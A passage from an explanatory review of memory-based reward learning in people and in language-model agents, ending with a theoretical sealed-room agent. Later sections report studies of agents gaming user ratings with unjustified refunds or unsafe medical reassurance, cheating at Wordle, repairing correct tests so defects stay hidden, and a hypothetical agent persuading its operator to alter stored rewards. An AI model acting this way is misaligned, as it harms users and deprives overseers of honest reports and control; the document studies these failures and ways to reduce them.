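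A second sample of 223 people showed the same effects of changeable decks and uncertainty. But Nicholas and colleagues had recruited 418 and 401 people for the two samples, then excluded 120 and 124 of them because they had not adapted faster to frequent swaps in a separate task without objects. So the results may not apply to people who don't notice or respond to such changes.

Lengyel and Dayan expected single memories to be most useful early in learning. In the card game, single memories also helped after a change made earlier experience with the decks misleading. But the same choices could come from one learning system that shifts its attention between colour and object. Nicholas and colleagues consider this less likely because other behavioural and brain evidence suggests separate memory systems, and because participants later remembered an object better if they had chosen according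 to its value.

### Working memory and habit

Working memory and habit are alternatives to a running average, as are episodic memories, which are memories of single past events. Working memory keeps a few items in mind for a short time. A habit can make a response more likely simply because the person has made it before. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found that a combination of working memory and habit explained learning better than models that included a running average of reward.

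Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, healthy adults and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants learned which of three keys was correct for each picture in a set of two to six, and the feedback was always accurate. Working memory was enough for nearly perfect performance with two pictures. People learned more slowly with six, so any process slower than working memory should have been easier to detect.

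Each picture had two wrong keys, so the task can test how people learn from failure. Suppose someone has pressed one wrong key three times and the other once. A running average of reward would be lower for the first key, so if people choose using running averages, their next mistake should more often be the second. When there were few pictures, people avoided the wrong key they had pressed more often. With six pictures, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that condition. Late in learning, participants in two datasets tended to repeat that key.

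Models that combined working memory with a running average could not reproduce this pattern, even when the running average ignored failures. Working memory still contributed enough to make repeated errors less likely. The best model added a habit that strengthens the response after every press:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and the key pressed, and α is the step size, which could differ between correct and incorrect presses. H moves towards 1 even after a mistake, because the formula does not use reward as a target. The habit therefore partly cancels working memory's tendency to avoid errors.

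A person relying on this habit alone would never learn which key is correct. But if working memory leads them to the correct key on eight of ten occasions, the habit becomes strongest for that key, and they will then favour it even after the answer is no longer in working memory. Collins showed in simulations that such a habit can look like an estimate of reward, especially in tasks with only two options, where there is only one wrong choice.

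A task with perfectly accurate feedback might discourage averaging, because one correct answer is enough to show which choice is right. In the seventh dataset, 34 participants therefore received misleading feedback on 8 or 23 per cent of trials. A model combining working memory and habit again fitted the data best. A model that also included a running average fitted worse overall but could reproduce the error pattern. Collins therefore does not rule out that people average rewards in other tasks. Some earlier experiments support this possibility, because people's choices in a later test without feedback matched what a running average would predict.

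### More memory than a few values

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested running averages in a task much closer to the slot machines. In this task, 862 people made 617,871 choices among four options whose rewards drifted between 1 and 100 points. Each game lasted 150 trials and had its own pattern of rewards.

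The researchers replaced parts of a standard model with neural networks, which could learn almost any formula from the data, rather than comparing only hand-written equations. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the participants and tested them on the choices of other participants. Random guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices correctly.

| Model | What it can use to update its predictions | Choices predicted |
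|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten model | The latest reward and the old value of the chosen option, with a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Flexible update | The same information, with a learned formula | 60.8% |
| Flexible update with context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory | A learned summary of past rewards, and another of past actions | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | Any learned combination of past actions and rewards | 68.3% |

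The flexible update performed barely better than the handwritten formula, and the formula it learned was very similar. The running average therefore failed because a single value per option leaves out information that people use, not because the researchers had chosen the wrong equation.

For example, people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. Suppose one option paid 40 and then 60, while another paid 80 and then 60. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting value of 50, their running averages are 52.5 and 62.5, so a learner that uses these averages should prefer the second option, even though only the first option's reward rose. People also tended to choose one option many times in a row and then try all four in turn. Of the three hybrid models, the one with separate memory came closest to reproducing these sequences.

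However, that model doesn't retrieve individual outcomes. Some parts of its memory respond mainly to the last few rewards, and others to rewards over the whole game. These summaries determine how strongly it reacts to the latest reward. Eckstein and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence against the idea that people use only a few simple averages, but their results are compatible with a larger set of summaries updated after each reward. They also fitted one model to everyone, so part of its advantage may come from adapting to differences between people, although additional analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the main results.

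*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict choices. For people choosing among four options with changing rewards, the programs suggested that the latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options move gradually towards an average of recent rewards.

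This rule makes the unusual prediction that a high reward on the last trial encourages people to repeat their choice, but high rewards on earlier trials encourage them to switch, because those earlier rewards raise the values of the other options. The researchers found this pattern in the data. They still describe their programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict choices well without working the way the brain does.

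### Telling the kinds of memory apart

The rule that replaces the old value makes the slot-machine results harder to interpret. In the best-fitting sampling model of Bornstein and colleagues, the average step size was 0.73. At that setting, the model draws a machine's latest outcome 73 per cent of the time and one of its last two outcomes 93 per cent of the time. A person who kept only the last reward from each of the four machines in mind would make similar choices. The sampling model's better fit is evidence against the particular running average it was compared with, but it doesn't show that people searched their memories of individual past trials.

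Experiments can separate these explanations when they predict different changes in behaviour.

| Possible basis for the choice | Effect of a reminder of an old win | Effect of repeatedly pressing the same wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Running average of reward | None | The person avoids that key |
| Memory of a single event | The person tends to choose the same machine again | The person avoids the key if they recall a failure |
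| Working memory | None, because the outcome is no longer in mind | The person avoids the key for a short time |
| Habit | At most the same as a reminder of an old loss | The person tends to press that key again |

The ticket experiment matches the second row, and the errors with six pictures match the fourth. These findings are compatible because the tasks were different and people can use more than one kind of memory. To rely on working memory in the card game, participants would have had to keep dozens of objects in mind for up to 30 trials, so Nicholas and colleagues think it is an unlikely explanation there. Collins's participants saw the same few pictures repeatedly and had little reason to recall a particular occasion.

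Choices based on single memories can also be hard to distinguish from planning. *Episodic retrieval for model-based evaluation* shows in simulations that a learner can evaluate a sequence of actions by recalling past events one after another, if each memory makes related ones easier to recall. Its choices would then resemble those of a planner with a learned model. This makes it even harder to identify planning from choices in the two-step task, which Akam and colleagues had already found difficult.

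### Before the choice or during it

People can also connect separate memories to predict a reward they have never received. They might do this when they face a choice, or earlier, when they first learn about the reward. In *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences*, Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2025) scanned the brains of 39 people to study when they make these connections.

Participants first learned that certain pictures followed others. They then learned that some of the second pictures led to a reward. Finally, they chose between the pictures that had come first, which had never been directly paired with reward. Most people preferred the picture linked to the rewarded one, so they must have combined what they had learned in the two stages at some point.

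The pictures were faces, scenes and objects, which produce different patterns of brain activity. A program trained to recognise these patterns could detect signs that someone was remembering a picture that was not on the screen. When these signs were stronger during reward learning than during choice, people chose more accurately. There was weak evidence that they also chose faster. This suggests that people often associate the reward with the first picture in advance, so they don't have to work out the connection when they choose.

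The timing also depended on how the pictures were linked. In one condition, two first pictures led to the same second picture. When that second picture brought a reward, two memories competed for retrieval, which should make it harder to update both in advance. In the other condition, one first picture led to either of two second pictures. During the final choices, signs of remembering the rewarded picture were more common in the first condition, as expected if people had left more of the updating until then.

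The design did not let the researchers measure remembering during reward learning in the condition with two first pictures. The brain activity might also reflect people strengthening the link between two pictures rather than passing on a reward. But if people do make the connection in advance, they can choose later by comparing stored values, even though those values came from combining memories. A preference based on memory therefore does not prove that people computed the prediction from memory when they needed it.

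Eye movements give more direct evidence that people retrieve memories while making a choice. In *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) tracked people's gaze as they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had originally seen the relevant information, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network trained to weigh the expected benefit of each retrieval against the resources it uses reproduced both the choices and the eye movements.

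Nicholas and Mattar (2026) argue in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events* that detailed memories, like the raw records McCallum favoured, let people wait to see which details matter. Someone who remembers a restaurant meal in detail can later use that memory to choose a quiet place to talk, even if they were thinking only about the food at the time.

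## How do language-model agents learn from stored outcomes?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so an agent built on one can learn from a finished task only if something outside the model keeps a record. Usually, the program around the model saves a text account of each attempt, including the task, what the agent did and whether it worked. When a new request arrives, the program searches these accounts and copies the most relevant ones into the prompt, which changes how the model acts without changing its weights. Developers could retrain the model instead, but this takes much more computation and can make the model lose abilities it had before.

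Early systems retrieved accounts of past tasks based only on their similarity to the new task. But the most similar past task may have ended in failure, or its solution may have depended on a detail that the new task lacks. Later systems therefore also use outcomes to learn which accounts are worth retrieving.

### Similarity first, then utility

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each memory entry contains a request, an experience and a utility. A separate model turns the request into a list of numbers for comparison. The experience is a language model's summary of the attempt. The utility is an estimate of the reward the agent receives when the entry is in its prompt.

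Retrieval has two stages. The program first finds the entries with the most similar requests and drops any below a minimum similarity. If none remain, the model works without memory. The program then ranks the remaining entries by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × utility

and puts the top few in the prompt. It first converts both quantities to a common scale by subtracting the candidates' mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, three candidates might be scored as follows.

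| Entry | Similarity | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.61 |

A search by similarity alone would put A first, although the agent has usually failed with it.

After the task, the agent receives a reward r, and the program updates the utility of every entry that was in the prompt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The utility is a running average with step size α. The program also stores a summary of the new attempt, with a standard starting utility.

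Neural episodic control and MemRL update their stored values in much the same way, but an entry in neural episodic control belongs to a situation and an action, while a MemRL entry is a piece of text that the model may follow, misread or ignore. MemRL also keeps the account of what the agent did but discards each outcome after the update, so it cannot later check which tasks produced an entry's utility.

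### What the convergence proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that the utility of an entry for a given request approaches the expected reward with that entry in the prompt. The proof assumes that the model and the scoring method stay the same, that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and that the agent uses the entry for that request infinitely often. After t updates, the average error is (1 − α)ᵗ times the initial error. At α = 0.3, less than 3 per cent of the initial error remains after ten updates.

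Individual utility estimates remain noisy because the step size, α, is fixed. The variance of the utility approaches α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. If 60 per cent of tasks with the entry succeed, the utility will typically be wrong by about 0.21 at α = 0.3, even after thousands of tasks.

An entry has one utility, although the agent may retrieve it for many requests. In the long run, the utility should approach the average reward over those requests. But the utility also affects which requests the agent retrieves the entry for, so the average changes as the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues argue that the process still converges. They treat retrieval and updating as alternating steps that improve the same objective, which combines expected utility with a penalty for departing from retrieval by similarity.

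The derived rule gives every similar entry some probability of retrieval, whereas the program retrieves only those with the highest scores. An entry that drops out of the top few after an unlucky failure may therefore never be retrieved again, as in the hot stove effect. The analysis also covers only one entry at a time, while the program usually puts several in the prompt and gives them all the same reward.

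### Gains on old and new tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the system by letting agents attempt the same tasks ten times, with feedback after each attempt. In a separate test, they froze the store and gave the agents new tasks. The table compares MemRL with MemP, an earlier system that stores step-by-step procedures without learned utilities. The figures for repeated tasks are success rates in the last round.

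| Benchmark | Repeated: no memory | Repeated: MemP | Repeated: MemRL | New: no memory | New: MemP | New: MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 48.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Operating-system tasks | 67.4% | 73.6% | 78.8% | 67.3% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| Database tasks | 86.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.7% | 88.5% | 94.9% | 83.6% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
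| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35.7% | 52.2% | 57.0% | – | – | – |

In programming, the gain over no memory shrank from 11 points on repeated tasks to about 2 on new ones, so most of the gain came from having tried the same problems before. The exam gains also came mostly from repeated attempts. An agent that could retrieve only its own earlier attempts at the same question eventually solved 61.0 per cent at least once, compared with 60.6 per cent for full MemRL. The exam questions have little in common, so experience with one rarely helps with another. In ALFWorld and the operating-system tasks, where many tasks are similar, the gains carried over to new tasks.

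In the operating-system tasks, agents did best when the retrieval score combined similarity and utility, with λ = 0.5. Performance stopped improving when they retrieved memories by similarity alone, and became erratic when they retrieved by utility alone. On a subset of the exam, agents did best with three memory entries in the prompt, and worse with one or five.

### Credit for earlier memories

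MemRL credits only the entries in the current prompt. But an entry can also be useful because it helped the agent write a better entry later. Suppose the agent reads entry A while solving a task and writes entry B, then reads B and writes entry C. If C leads to a success, MemRL raises only C's utility.

Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, extend the update to such chains. Their program records the "parents" of each entry, which are the entries that were in the prompt when the agent created it. After a task with reward R, the program computes an error for each entry m that it retrieved:

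δ = R + γQ(new) − Q(m)

Q(new) is the value of the newly created entry and starts at the average of its parents' values. The program then passes the error back through the record of parents, multiplying it by (γλ)ᵈ for an entry d generations back. Here λ controls how quickly credit fades, not the balance between similarity and utility.

Suppose every value is 0.5, γ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and the step size is 0.1. A success with C gives δ = 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. C's value rises by 0.075, B's by 0.0225 and A's by about 0.007. The reward is passed back through generations of memories in the same way that it would be passed back through the time steps of an episode.

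On five benchmarks of programming, tool use and similar work, agents with MemQ succeeded on an average of 56.2 per cent of new tasks, compared with 53.7 per cent for MemP, 53.2 per cent for MemRL and 48.5 per cent without memory. MemQ's advantage over MemRL was 5.7 points in programming but only 0.2 points in operating-system tasks. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, MemQ was less than one point ahead of the best alternative. Liao and colleagues suggest that this is because self-contained questions give an agent little chance to reuse a procedure.

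Passing credit to earlier generations accounted for much of the improvement. When Liao and colleagues turned this off but kept the term γQ(new), which counts the value of a new entry, success on new tasks fell by 4 to 9 points on the three benchmarks they checked. It fell by only 2 to 6 points when they turned off both. Counting the value of a new entry therefore seems to help only if earlier entries also receive credit.

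The parent record shows which entries were in the model's prompt, but not which ones the model used. Even if A was irrelevant to the task that produced B, A still receives part of the credit for C. MemQ thus passes rewards further back but does not determine which entries contributed to them.

### The memory-reward trap

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, tasks succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time when the retrieved entries had the highest utilities and 21.5 per cent of the time when they had the lowest. This difference may mean that the utilities identify helpful entries, but it would also appear if some entries were retrieved more often on easy tasks.

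Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse this problem using four quantities:

- μ is the average reward on tasks for which the agent retrieved the entry.
- v₁ is the average reward if someone always added the entry to the prompt, with the mix of tasks and the other entries held fixed.
- v₀ is the average reward under the same conditions if someone always left it out.
- θ = v₁ − v₀ is what the entry contributes.

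The utility estimates μ, because μ is the average of the rewards the program sees. Ranking entries by usefulness requires θ. If the utility Q̂ is a plain average of n independent outcomes with variance σ², then

E[(Q̂ − v₁)²] = (μ − v₁)² + σ²/n

E[(Q̂ − θ)²] = (μ − θ)² + σ²/n

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is chance error. There is no cross term because Q̂ equals μ on average. More outcomes increase n, which shrinks the second term towards zero, but n doesn't appear in the first term.

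Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 60 per cent. One entry contains no useful information, but its wording matches only easy tasks. Adding the entry to a prompt doesn't change the success rate, so v₁ and v₀ are both 0.6 and θ is 0. But the entry's utility approaches 0.9 because the agent retrieves it only for easy tasks. The bias relative to v₁ is 0.3, and σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

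| Outcomes averaged | Squared bias | Chance error, squared | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.00009 | 0.30 |

A designer who reads the utility as the entry's contribution makes an even larger error, because this compares 0.9 with 0. Subtracting the overall success rate of 0.6 still leaves an apparent contribution of 0.3. Comparing easy tasks only with other easy tasks would give the correct answer, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but the program would need to know which tasks were easy.

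A memory entry can contribute nothing or do harm, yet the average reward is higher when the agent retrieves it than when it doesn't. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. The entry may also have a high utility because it often appears in the prompt beside a useful one, and both receive the same reward.

The trap affects behaviour when a useless entry competes with a useful one. Suppose the useful entry raises success on hard tasks from 30 to 50 per cent, and the agent retrieves it only for those tasks. Its utility approaches 0.5, while the useless entry's is 0.9. If both match a hard request and there is room for only one, the program may choose the useless entry. That entry's utility will then fall as the agent fails hard tasks. But even if the agent retrieves it equally often for easy and hard tasks, its utility settles at 0.6, still above the useful entry's 0.5.

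Some memories make an agent perform worse. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across several applications, an agent completed 23.8 per cent of the tasks without memory, but only 17.0 per cent when it retrieved memories by similarity alone.

### More exploration and fewer entries

Many entries in a large store have never received any feedback. By the end of training on the operating-system tasks, 44.9 per cent of MemRL's entries had never been updated. One remedy is to give rarely used entries a bonus, which is how learners often overcome the hot stove effect.

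Yang and colleagues tested whether MemRL gives credit to stored entries that didn't contribute to a success. They removed the instructions from a tenth of the entries stored in its first round but kept the titles, so the agent could still retrieve those entries. An entry without instructions can't have caused a success, so any increase in its utility after a success is misplaced credit.

| System, after ten rounds | Success rate | Average increases in utility for sabotaged entries | Share of blank entries in the final store |
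|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with an exploration bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The bonus nearly doubled the misplaced credit and reduced the success rate by 0.8 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The analysis predicts the increase in misplaced credit, since trying more entries puts more useless ones in prompts where the agent succeeds anyway. Blank entries also multiplied, because when the agent retrieved one, it tended to write another with the same blank instruction.

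Exploration would require many tasks even without the trap. By Yang and colleagues' formula, estimating every μ in a store of 1,000 entries to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to 530 outcomes per entry. With five entries in each prompt, this would take up to 106,000 tasks, and would still estimate μ rather than θ.

RoMeRL limits the number of entries instead. For each task, it keeps at most four attempts:

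- the most efficient success;
- the first success that followed a failure;
- the failure with the highest utility, as long as it exceeds a threshold;
- the most recent failure.

In RoMeRL, a new attempt either replaces a stored one or is discarded. The updates are the same as in MemRL, but each slot gets more of them. In the operating-system tasks, only 9.0 per cent of RoMeRL's entries had no feedback. Across three benchmarks, its average score was 0.753, compared with 0.724 for MemRL and 0.672 without memory. Its store was 84 per cent smaller, and it made 21 per cent fewer calls to the language model. It did slightly worse than MemRL on one of the two AppWorld measures.

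The smaller store has fewer entries that can receive misplaced credit. Replacement removes some of these entries but doesn't correct the utility of those that remain, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It also introduces another error, because a new attempt starts with the utility of the one it replaces. At RoMeRL's step size of 0.3, 17 per cent of the difference between that starting value and the correct average remains after five updates.

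### Measuring what a memory adds

A direct way to estimate an entry's contribution is to run the same task with and without it. *MemCredit* (2026) defines credit this way and notes that the result depends on what else is in the prompt. If two entries contain the same essential fact, removing either one may make no difference, so both appear useless, but deleting both would lose the fact. *MemCredit* therefore also measures an entry's effect when only some of the others are present.

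Some agents rewrite one long memory after each task. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) shows that a new version may be useful mainly because of what it kept from the previous one. Crediting the latest rewrite with the whole benefit would therefore encourage rewrites that add nothing.

Running every task twice is expensive and often impossible. For example, an agent can't send the same customer two different replies and compare the ratings. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) randomises retrieval instead. The program fills most of the prompt as usual but reserves a few places for entries that it picks at random with known probabilities. In the example above, the useless entry would then appear on hard tasks as often as on easy ones. The success rate would be 60 per cent with or without the entry, so its estimated contribution would correctly be zero.

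Randomisation can also retrieve entries that the usual search never finds. On two benchmarks of questions about long conversations, Behnam and Wang found that the search failed to retrieve 54 per cent and 67 per cent of the necessary memories. Adding or deleting a memory that the search never finds doesn't change the answers, so a program that estimates usefulness from such changes can't distinguish a useful one from a worthless one.

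With random places, the probability that the program rated a necessary memory above an unnecessary one rose from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.66. This signal is still weak, partly because each memory appears only five or six times, given 90 questions, two random places per question and 32 memories. At a success rate of 60 per cent, an average of six outcomes is typically wrong by 0.2. Estimates for a single question did better, at 0.78, but Behnam and Wang found no way to combine them that predicted a memory's value for new questions.

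Outcomes can also affect what an agent writes down. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compares memories written with and without knowledge of the official result by an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which practised each robot task for 20 episodes. Knowing the result raised the success rate from 25 to 65 per cent for installing a gear and from 35 to 50 per cent for collecting coffee beans. But success fell from 90 to 65 per cent for putting a peg in a hole and from 60 to 30 per cent for tightening a nut. Twenty episodes are too few to explain these differences, but the results suggest that adding outcomes to a memory doesn't reliably improve it.

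### When a high rating rewards the wrong thing

The trap comes from crediting the wrong entry. An agent can also learn badly when it credits the right one, if the reward doesn't measure what its owner wants.

Suppose a customer-service agent receives a reward of 1 for each high rating, and only 30 per cent of the customers who ask for refunds are entitled to them. If the agent follows the company's policy, 60 per cent of these customers give it a high rating. If it refunds everyone, 95 per cent do. A stored entry that recommends refunding everyone therefore raises the average reward from these customers by 0.35. Randomised retrieval would measure this effect correctly and make the agent more confident in the entry, although 70 per cent of the refunds would be unjustified. More accurate credit assignment can therefore make the agent more likely to break the company's policy to earn high ratings.

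The second error resembles the over-optimisation of a learned reward model, but the agent's weights don't change and its records may be completely accurate. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this error deployment-time reward hacking in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They simulated 100 rounds of conversations between users and a service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs contained a recent case in which the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation, but it shows that one stored outcome can be enough to change an agent's behaviour.

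In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 for the effect, using 40 prepared cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In a medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the harmful pattern in more than 60 per cent of the cases, GPT-5 least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without the histories, no model acted unsafely in any case.

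The comparison with no memory is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote those histories to make harmful actions look successful, so the rates measure how readily the models follow such a pattern, not how often it would arise in ordinary use.

An agent that learns from stored outcomes could fairly easily come to favor unsafe shortcuts if users reward convenience. *MemEvoBench* (2026) simulates users who give bad feedback to safe answers that inconvenience them and good feedback to risky shortcuts. *TAME* (2026) argues that even harmless tasks can have shortcuts that raise the score but are unreliable or unsafe. If the agent keeps whatever scored well, these shortcuts make up a growing share of its store, and it retrieves them more often.

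An agent that remembers how it cheated can easily do so again. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games, in a setting where they could find the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated in some runs, often only after several games, and an agent that had cheated once almost always did so again. This may be partly because it already knew where to find the solution.

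Accurate records can mislead an agent even when nobody has rewarded bad behaviour. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes coding agents that learned a legitimate way to repair faulty tests, then used it on correct tests, where the repair hid a defect in the program. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and only 54.4 per cent afterwards.

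### Reducing the effect

Shao and colleagues told the agents that their memories were only for reference and that they should decide independently. This reduced the average rate of harmful choices in the four scenarios from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, still far below its original level.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train on tasks they generate themselves. Unlike the agents above, these change their weights. During training, a separate language model reviewed their tasks, reasoning and results and added warnings to their instructions. The researchers then tested the trained models on 41 cases from the same four scenarios, each with three successful and three failed past attempts. In the medical cases, caution that turned out to be unnecessary had lowered past scores, and the worst consequences of false reassurance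 were missing because those patients left no feedback.

The table gives the average share of cases in which six models resisted the pattern in their memories.

| Scenario | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed safety instructions during training | With the reviewer during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 27% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Sales | 17% | 15% | 22% | 32% |
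| Medicine | 92% | 71% | 79% | 85% |
| Finance | 100% | 77% | 75% | 93% |
| All cases | 60% | 46% | 51% | 61% |

The reviewer roughly reversed the damage done by self-training, but its effect varied widely between models. Resistance rose from 34 to 73 per cent in one model with 8 billion weights, but stayed at 59 per cent in the smallest model tested. Shi and colleagues had also told the reviewer to watch for unnecessary compensation and similar attempts to please users, which is close to what the service cases test. The models still followed the misleading ratings in 70 per cent of those cases.

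## What if the learner predicts the stored reward instead of the reward given?

The record of a reward is stored on a computer, where a person, a program or an accident can alter it. If an operator gives a reward of 0.7 and someone later changes the record to 1, the learners described so far try to predict the 0.7 that was given, while an agent that is "memory-based" in the second sense predicts the number that the computer will hold later, which is 1.

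### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that would have no reason to seek power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints a message, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its messages only to increase its total reward in the current episode.

No information can leave the room while its one door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. A new episode begins only when an operator starts one, and the door then locks again. The agent's messages can therefore affect the outside world only after the operator has left, when the agent already has all its rewards for that episode. One proposed design for the room is a glass box inside two concrete ones,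 with a vacuum in each gap and explosives that destroy the computer if air leaks in.

The agent is a mathematical construction that would take far too much computation to run. Its world-models are programs that take in a sequence of actions and produce observations and rewards. The agent gives each program a starting probability and updates it according to how well the program predicted what happened. It then plans the next episode with the most probable world-model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from the results. At least one of the world-models has to describe the real world correctly, including the people and computers in it.

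A correct world-model can be dangerous without the sealed room. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) discusses AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent of Hutter's that plans far ahead. AIXI would probably come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If AIXI could take over the world and control that key, it would. In the sealed room, the same belief gives the agent no reason to influence the outside world, because the operator has pressed every key that matters before the door opens. The agent becomes dangerous there only if it adopts a different world-model.

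### Two world-models with the same past

The first world-model, ν\*, outputs the reward that the operator enters. The second, ν†, continues its simulation for another year and outputs the value that the computer's memory then holds for that reward.

Suppose an episode consists of two messages, each with its own reward. The table shows what the two world-models predict for four pairs of messages.

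| The agent's two messages | Rewards the operator enters | What happens to the memory during the year | Total predicted by ν\* | Total predicted by ν† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful answer, then a clear summary | 0.7 and 0.8 | Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A careless answer, then a clear summary | 0.2 and 0.5 | Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A careful answer, then a plea to change the stored rewards to 1 | 0.7 and 0.1 | The operator changes both to 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
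| A careful answer, then advice that leads someone to wipe the disk | 0.7 and 0.8 | Both values become 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

An agent that has only sent messages like those in the first two rows has no evidence for preferring one world-model to the other. If it initially considered ν\* twice as probable as ν†, it will still do so after a million such steps.

The second world-model has to predict more than the first. The agent continues to act during the year, and a later message could also lead someone to alter the memory. But when ν† predicts the reward for a message, its input includes only the actions up to that point, so it has to predict the later actions using the agent's actual policy.

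If it filled them in at random, the agent would persuade someone to change the record in some of the simulated years. Suppose this happened in one simulated year in ten, with the record changed to 1, and the operator had just entered 0.7. The average prediction would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, and the world-model would lose probability to ν\* as long as the records stayed intact. The first world-model avoids this problem because the operator enters the reward before the agent acts again.

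### The definitions

The paper defines these world-models in terms of features of the real world. A feature F assigns the world's state a number between 0 and 1, and F(i, j) is its value for step j of episode i. The feature F\* is the reward the operator provides. In the formulas below, a is the sequence of actions up to that step, and an arrow means "has a causal effect on".

- A world-model ν **associates reward with** F if its rewards have the same probabilities as F would have in the real world, whatever the agent does. In symbols, P(r(i, j) = x | a) under ν equals P(F(i, j) = x | a) in the real world for every action sequence, step and value x. Cohen and colleagues also say that ν "models" F.
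- A world-model is **memory-based** if it associates reward with a feature F for which F(i, j) = F\*(i, j) as long as the agent follows its own policy, but there is a chain "action in episode i → outside event → F(i, j)".
- A world-model is **benign** if it associates reward with a feature F for which no such chain exists.

The first definition has to cover every action sequence because an agent compares actions it may never take. If ν associates reward with F, a plan that maximises reward according to ν also maximises F in the real world. So an agent that plans with ν\* tries to get high rewards from the operator, while one that plans with ν† tries to get high numbers into the memory a year later.

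A benign world-model can still take account of the outside world. For example, it can predict lower rewards from an operator who heard bad news before entering the room, because nothing the agent does in this episode affects that news. A benign world-model also doesn't guarantee good answers, because an agent that plans with ν\* benefits from a wrong answer that convinces the operator.

The physical memory matters less than the name "memory-based" suggests. A world-model could output the contents of the memory just before the door opened and still be benign, because no outside event could yet have changed them in response to the agent's messages. Another could be memory-based even if it output the rewards printed in a report a year later, provided such reports had always been accurate.

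### Why the agent would look beyond the room

An agent that plans with ν\* would never choose the plea in the third row of the table, because it lowers the operator's rewards from 1.5 to 0.8. With ν†, the choice depends on whether the plea is likely to work. If the operator changes the record with probability q, the predicted total is

0.8 + 1.2q

This is more than 1.5 if q is above 0.58. If the agent could find a subtler message that still earned a reward of 0.8 from the operator, even a tiny chance of success would make sending that message the better choice.

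The agent would also have a reason to protect the memory. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the disk would fail during the year and leave zeros, ν† would predict an average of 1.43 for the first row instead of 1.5. The agent could raise this average by persuading the operator to guard the computer or copy the disk.

The agent still tries to maximise only the rewards for the short episode, but according to ν†, those rewards depend on what happens outside for a year after the door opens. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence events after the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a safe-looking causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent plans with its own world-model, not the designer's diagram. They try to exclude ν† by giving a lower starting probability to world-models that need more computation.

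### A complete model with the wrong target

ν† makes a model-based prediction, in the sense used for the doors and levers, because it doesn't search for similar situations or combine their outcomes. It may simulate the operator, the computer and the town outside perfectly, and its only error is to use the wrong number in the simulation as the reward.

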